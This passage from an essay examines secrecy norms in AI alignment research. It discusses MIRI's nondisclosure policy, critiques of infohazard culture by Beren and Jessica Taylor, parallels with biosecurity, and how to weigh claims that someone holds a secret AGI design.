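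MIRI could have separated these effects by letting participants at some retreats publish freely and asking a few trusted outsiders to rate the ideas without knowing which retreat each came from. Without such a comparison, the reports are decent evidence of how the retreats felt but weak evidence of how good the ideas were. MIRI expected the policy to speed up its research significantly overall, but the most exciting part of the private work largely failed, and no published result supports that expectation.

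The flinch is plausible, but it depends on believing that stray insights are dangerous. Someone who shares Neel Nanda's view that newcomers overthink these harms would have much less reason to flinch. To that extent, the closed rooms relieved a problem that the fear of exfohazards had created.

### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares also listed five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their work. Visitors and remote colleagues would give less feedback. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. The secrecy would also take time to administer and have social downsides.

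MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment. Soares was not very worried about the loss to researchers elsewhere, and thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full.

The drawback of secrecy that worried him least is its effect on people outside MIRI. One reader of the announcement was planning a dissertation on how to limit an agent's impact on its surroundings, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. A student who might join MIRI in five years could learn the subject only from what MIRI put online, this reader said, and even rough fragments would help.

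Conjecture conceded a similar loss while defending its own restrictions. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* describes 99 percent of ideas as "brain food", which is valuable only because people share it. If that is roughly right, a rule that keeps everything private by default gives up most of the value of ordinary ideas to keep a few dangerous ones secret. Conjecture therefore restricted only certain kinds of information.

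Isolation can also help a field. If every team reads the same papers, they may all overlook the same fatal flaw, while separate teams are more likely to make different mistakes. But the field benefits only when the teams compare their results, and MIRI was considering very long delays before sharing its own.

### Ideas that nobody checks

Beren (2023), who started out in favour of secrecy, makes some of the most detailed complaints about it. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* describes what happened to people in AI safety who believed they had found something dangerous. Beren doesn't oppose all secrecy, and would expect people to keep quiet about a new technique that made training a hundred times faster.

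Beren often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous and later learned what the idea was. Many times it had been in the machine learning literature for several years, and few people used it because its results were mixed. The people who had these ideas rarely searched the literature, because they didn't intend to pursue a dangerous idea and saw little point in spending days finding out whether it was new. So they never learned that it was old, and they came to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to think of.

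Even a thorough literature search can mislead, because researchers struggle to publish negative results. An apparent gap may be an obvious idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. The researcher with the half page of notes could miss these failures too, but she can search for her shortcut without revealing it, and she should do so before worrying about who else might read the notes.

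Feedback from other people is harder to replace. Suppose the shortcut has a flaw, and each of five trusted colleagues has a 10 percent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 41 percent. If she posts the notes and forty strangers read them, each with a 3 percent chance of noticing, the chance rises to 70 percent. A small group can do better than the forum if its members are expert enough, but Beren expects the experts to be overloaded with requests. Who gets chosen also depends on who was prominent when the group formed. If a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves in 1905, they would have left out Albert Einstein, who was then a patent clerk.

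One reply is that alignment is more like a single engineering project than a field of research. Small teams can build compilers and game engines with only the facts that are useful to them. But a theory of agents has no test comparable to running a compiler to see whether it works.

Beren also thinks that social rewards encourage people to exaggerate. Holding a dangerous idea can make a person seem both brilliant and responsible, and no one can show that the idea is worthless while it stays secret. Beren expects people to overvalue such ideas because sceptics cannot bet against them, as they can bet against an overpriced share and help bring its price down.

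The argument fits what Beren reports seeing, but these are one person's observations, and Beren doesn't count how many secret ideas turned out to be old or wrong. Beren could also judge only the ideas that people eventually revealed, and the most dangerous ones may be among those that stayed secret.

To counter the exaggeration, Beren would let people call something an infohazard only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

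- It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine learning community doesn't already know it.
- It has no implications for safety and is purely about capabilities.

The half page fails this test because nobody has tried the shortcut and it would help safety researchers too. Steven Byrnes objected that conditions like these suit research close to today's methods but would miss the parts of a new method. He compared current AI systems to aeroplanes in a world without rockets. Developing rocket fuel would be important progress towards a rocket, but it wouldn't make any aeroplane fly better. Similarly, a missing piece of agent theory could be important progress towards a new kind of AI without improving any current system.

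Byrnes is right about the second condition, which would also push a worried researcher to build the thing she fears. The fourth is too strict as well, because even a small benefit to safety would rule out the label, however great the danger. But Beren's conditions govern what people may *claim*, and a researcher can keep her notes private without claiming anything. Doing so removes the worst of the incentives Beren describes, because she gains no status from a secret nobody knows she has, but she still gets no feedback.

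### Secrets between colleagues

Secrecy can also divide the people inside an organisation. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected group that ran workshops on reasoning.) According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Soares announced the policy a year later.

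Taylor says that she and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to admit to having a secret project. Instead, they were told to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about the subject would make AGI arrive sooner. She later published similar work elsewhere, and invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it is.

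Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but that he felt misunderstood in some places. He recalled that they regularly miscommunicated, and gave an example about a plan for making the future safe. He did not dispute her description of the secrecy rules in that reply. Taylor also wrote that the secrecy had contributed to a psychotic episode she had later in 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attributed the episode mainly to a social circle outside MIRI, and she contested his explanation at length. The posts don't settle what caused the episode, but her account of the rules doesn't depend on the answer.

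One commenter objected to such rules, calling it "nuts" to hide research from colleagues who understood the dangers, because the whole point was for these people to outthink everyone else. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies restrict information even among people they trust, so that a slip gives away less, which was also why Conjecture wanted small groups.

The military comparison works well for leaks but poorly for productivity. An intelligence agency can often work out in advance who needs a fact to do their job, but in research nobody knows beforehand which half-finished ideas belong together. Under the rule Taylor describes, the executive would have to notice when two projects fit together, even if the researchers hadn't. The comparison also leaves out the strain on individuals. A commenter who had done classified work for an American company had the impression that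 staff who reported mental health or money problems risked losing their security clearance, which gave them a reason to hide those problems.

Rules like these can also protect the people who run them. Taylor complained that nobody could judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information needed to do so was secret. Beren warns that a leader can cite a hidden danger to justify any decision, or invoke the rules against a whistleblower. This matters even when nobody acts in bad faith, because a manager who sincerely believes in the danger is just as hard to correct.

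Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a research programme is making progress. In 2019 a donor to MIRI could read that the private work was progressing steadily, but couldn't look at the results. To its credit, MIRI itself reported the failure a year later. An organisation that preferred to say nothing could have continued for years without donors finding out.

### Information hazards and hidden conflicts

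Taylor has also argued that the concept of an information hazard tends to conceal a conflict between people. She starts from a standard result in decision theory: someone who reasons perfectly and has a fixed goal can't expect to do worse by learning a fact for free. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the left door has a 60 percent chance of being the right one. A player who knows only this picks the left door and wins 60 percent of the time. If a friend tells her where the prize is, she always wins. If the friend tells her something irrelevant, she ignores it and still wins 60 percent of the time. In symbols,

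Σ P(*o*) × max(*a*) E[*U* | *a*, *o*] ≥ max(*a*) Σ P(*o*) × E[*U* | *a*, *o*]

Here *o* is what she might learn, *a* is her action and E[*U* | *a*, *o*] is the value she expects from that action once she has learned *o*. Both sums run over everything she might learn. On the left she chooses her action after learning *o*, while on the right she commits to one beforehand.

If a fact does harm, either somebody reasons imperfectly or more than one person is involved. Taylor judged that 17 of the 33 types of hazard in Nick Bostrom's paper were adversarial or included adversarial situations. She judged another four to be borderline or to involve people whose interests differ. The remaining 12 mostly depended on people not being ideal reasoners, as with spoilers. She acknowledged that Bostrom's choice of examples might be biased.

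She could think of only an awkward example in which a fact harms perfect reasoners who all want the same thing. Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other, and they know of only one café. If they both see a billboard for a second café that is about as good, they may go to different ones.

Taylor concluded that when people talk about information hazards, somebody should ask who would use the information against whom, and who loses if it stays hidden. She was most suspicious of people who withhold a fact "for your own good", because they usually know it themselves and don't regret learning it.

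That suspicion doesn't apply to exfohazards, which by definition don't harm the person who learns them. Exfohazards can also exist among people who aren't enemies. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that ordinary secrets don't need a new word, but that the rarer case of knowledge that harms a whole group when the whole group has it does. People with different beliefs can also act as though they had different goals. An AI company and a safety researcher may both want everyone to survive and disagree only about whether a new agent would be dangerous. The researcher then has a reason to hide the shortcut from the company.

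Taylor's questions are still worth asking about the half page. The researcher wants to keep it from capabilities teams, but keeping it private would also deprive others, including safety researchers outside her circle and newcomers who might have built on it. Once she has named both groups, she can try to reach the second group without the first. She may also find that arguing directly with the company would do more good than silence, since people rarely change their plans because of a warning if they can't hear the reasons for it.

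Another suggestion is to call exfohazards "trade secrets". Its proposer thought this might win over people who find it preposterous that a little-known researcher has discovered something dangerous. The term is more modest, and it makes clear that one party wants an advantage over another. But customers can judge a company's secret recipe by tasting the product, while a group that withholds a theory of agents usually has no product by which outsiders can judge the theory.

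### Regulating the dangerous step

A bolder objection is that dangerous knowledge is safer when everyone has it. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* (MadHatter, 2023) argues that every dangerous process has a step that limits how fast anyone can carry it out, and that governments can regulate that step if they know about it. Many people know that fertiliser and fuel oil can make a bomb, so someone who buys a lot of both attracts attention. Likewise, a state that wants nuclear weapons needs centrifuges, and other states watch for the parts.

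Byrnes asked for specific cases and gave the example of an expert who finds an easy way to make a new pandemic virus with widely available equipment. MadHatter would follow the practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people responsible and publishes after about 90 days. MadHatter would wait much longer if the American public health agency took the warning seriously, and put the period at 90 days "plus or minus a few decades". Byrnes would never publish, because the agency has worked on defences against pandemics for decades and would not finish in three months, and because his example involves no special equipment to regulate. MadHatter accepted that the post should have covered this kind of disclosure.

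MadHatter also argued that the methods of virus research had long been more or less public. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical case in which someone with a high-school education in biology has six months, 10,000 dollars and a college laboratory to make a measles strain that defeats the vaccine. He put the chance of success at about zero, and asked whether anyone would raise it to 90 percent if they could. His example shows the gap between public knowledge and a usable method. In the case of AI agents, the researcher's notes might narrow that gap.

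MadHatter's argument works better where the limiting step is visible and hard to avoid. For large AI systems, that step might be the supply of processors, which governments could monitor without knowing anything about agent theory. But an implementation heuristic reduces the amount of computing an agent needs, and with a good enough heuristic, a group could build the agent with fewer processors than the regulator watches for. The regulator would therefore want to know about the heuristic early, which is a reason to tell the regulator privately, as MadHatter would do with a virus.

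### What happened in biosecurity

Within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, people working to prevent man-made pandemics have practised this kind of caution for years. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide to writing on the subject, lists lost progress and isolated knowledge among the risks of secrecy. Members of the community have described how these risks turn out in practice.

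Even senior people disagree about what is hazardous, and they can't easily explain their judgements without giving examples. Junior people therefore defer to them without learning the reasons. One researcher complained that newcomers focus on a few approved ideas, and was tired of being asked whether to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light. There were many other defences to explore, but people seemed reluctant to look for them.

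They also find it hard to argue about priorities. Comparing pandemics with AI as threats to humanity's survival requires describing how a pandemic could kill everyone, and that description may itself be hazardous. The same problem affects advice to governments. Buying high-quality powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population would cost 40 billion dollars, at 500 dollars each, and they last about five years. An official who asks why ordinary masks wouldn't do needs to hear which pathogens worry the adviser. If the adviser won't describe them, the official has to take the advice on trust or ignore it. A professor who sympathised with the movement couldn't see how its members expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

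Some of this silence has nothing to do with hazards. A grantmaker in the field said that writing things up takes time, and that funders worry about publicity and their relations with donors. She thought her organisation could become much more open without disclosing anything dangerous.

Agent theorists could easily fall into the same deference, since they too learn from a small number of senior people. The parallel is weaker in other ways. Biologists worried about a lethal virus can point to past outbreaks, while nobody has seen an untested shortcut do any harm. Biologists can also develop many defences without the dangerous details, because a good respirator works whichever virus is in the air. Alignment researchers often need the same mathematics that might help someone build the agent, so secrecy hinders their work on defences. But people in biosecurity envied the lively public debate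 about alignment, so secrecy has evidently done less damage to discussion in alignment.

The two fields also want to keep information from different people. Biologists fear someone who wants to kill and is unlikely to be swayed by argument. Agent theorists mostly fear companies that don't want a disaster but don't think one will happen. Openness might persuade those companies of the danger, so agent theorists who keep their work secret lose a chance to persuade that biologists guarding a recipe never had.

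### When someone claims to have a secret design

In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor wrote that an exchange at MIRI implied that the institute already knew of a working AGI design and that she could quickly come up with one herself. A commenter doubted this, asking why anyone would encourage her to work out a design that was too dangerous to tell her. The commenter suspected a severe miscommunication, and quoted a stronger wording in which Taylor called it a "claim" that MIRI had made. Taylor later concluded that Soares had known of no workable design, but she had no way to check at the time.

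When someone claims to be withholding a dangerous AI design, a reader can reasonably infer that the speaker believes there is something to hide, or wants others to believe it, but not that the design works or is new. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have an untested shortcut, and 20 of the shortcuts would really speed up AI. If half of those 20 researchers say they are withholding something dangerous, and a quarter of the other 980 mistakenly say the same, then only 10 of the 255 claims are true, or about 4 percent.

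Now suppose an outsider tests each claimant's program on new problems without seeing how the program works, and 90 percent of the good shortcuts pass, along with 5 percent of the others. An independent reviewer then reads the design in confidence and approves 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the rest. These numbers are all invented to illustrate how much each check can add.

| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
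| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher says so | 10 | 245 | 4% |
| The program also passed an outsider's test | 9 | 12 | 42% |
| An independent reviewer also approved the design | 7 | 1 | 85% |

The test needs hard problems, because the 2009 approximation of AIXI would have passed a test made up of small games, and it couldn't compete with what companies have now. The reviewer should be someone who knows the literature and doubts the claim, since a friend may share the researcher's blind spots. The reviewer could leak the design, and rivals would learn from a public success on the test that there is something to find. A researcher who fears that should keep the test results private as well as the design, and accept that strangers then won't believe her.

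Other evidence reveals less. A hash of the notes can prove when she had them, though not that they are valuable. A track record is better. If she has withheld ideas before and revealed them once someone else published the same thing, readers can see how many turned out to matter. They should trust her more if she has also disclosed the ones that failed.

The credibility of a claim about secret work also depends on what the speaker gains from being believed. Conjecture allows staff to say that they are working on a secret project, but nothing more. Saying this doesn't help them win an argument, so there is little reason to doubt it. There is more reason to doubt a fundraiser who hints at a breakthrough, because the fundraiser has much more to gain.

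Outsiders can learn even less from silence than from a claim. Researchers leave work unpublished for many ordinary reasons, and some feel they have no time to write. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, imagines someone who expects AGI within two years and thinks, "We can't be standing around writing." An institute that publishes little may be hiding a discovery, but it may just as well be busy or stuck.

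Taylor complained that people at MIRI who seemed to claim special knowledge used it to dismiss those who disagreed with them, but never to win bets or make persuasive arguments. The commenter replied that anyone who had such a design would never mention it to outsiders. That is a fair defence of silence, but it doesn't help someone who has already brought the design into an argument. If a researcher cites a withheld design as her reason for thinking AGI is near, her listeners are entitled to ask for a reason she can share.
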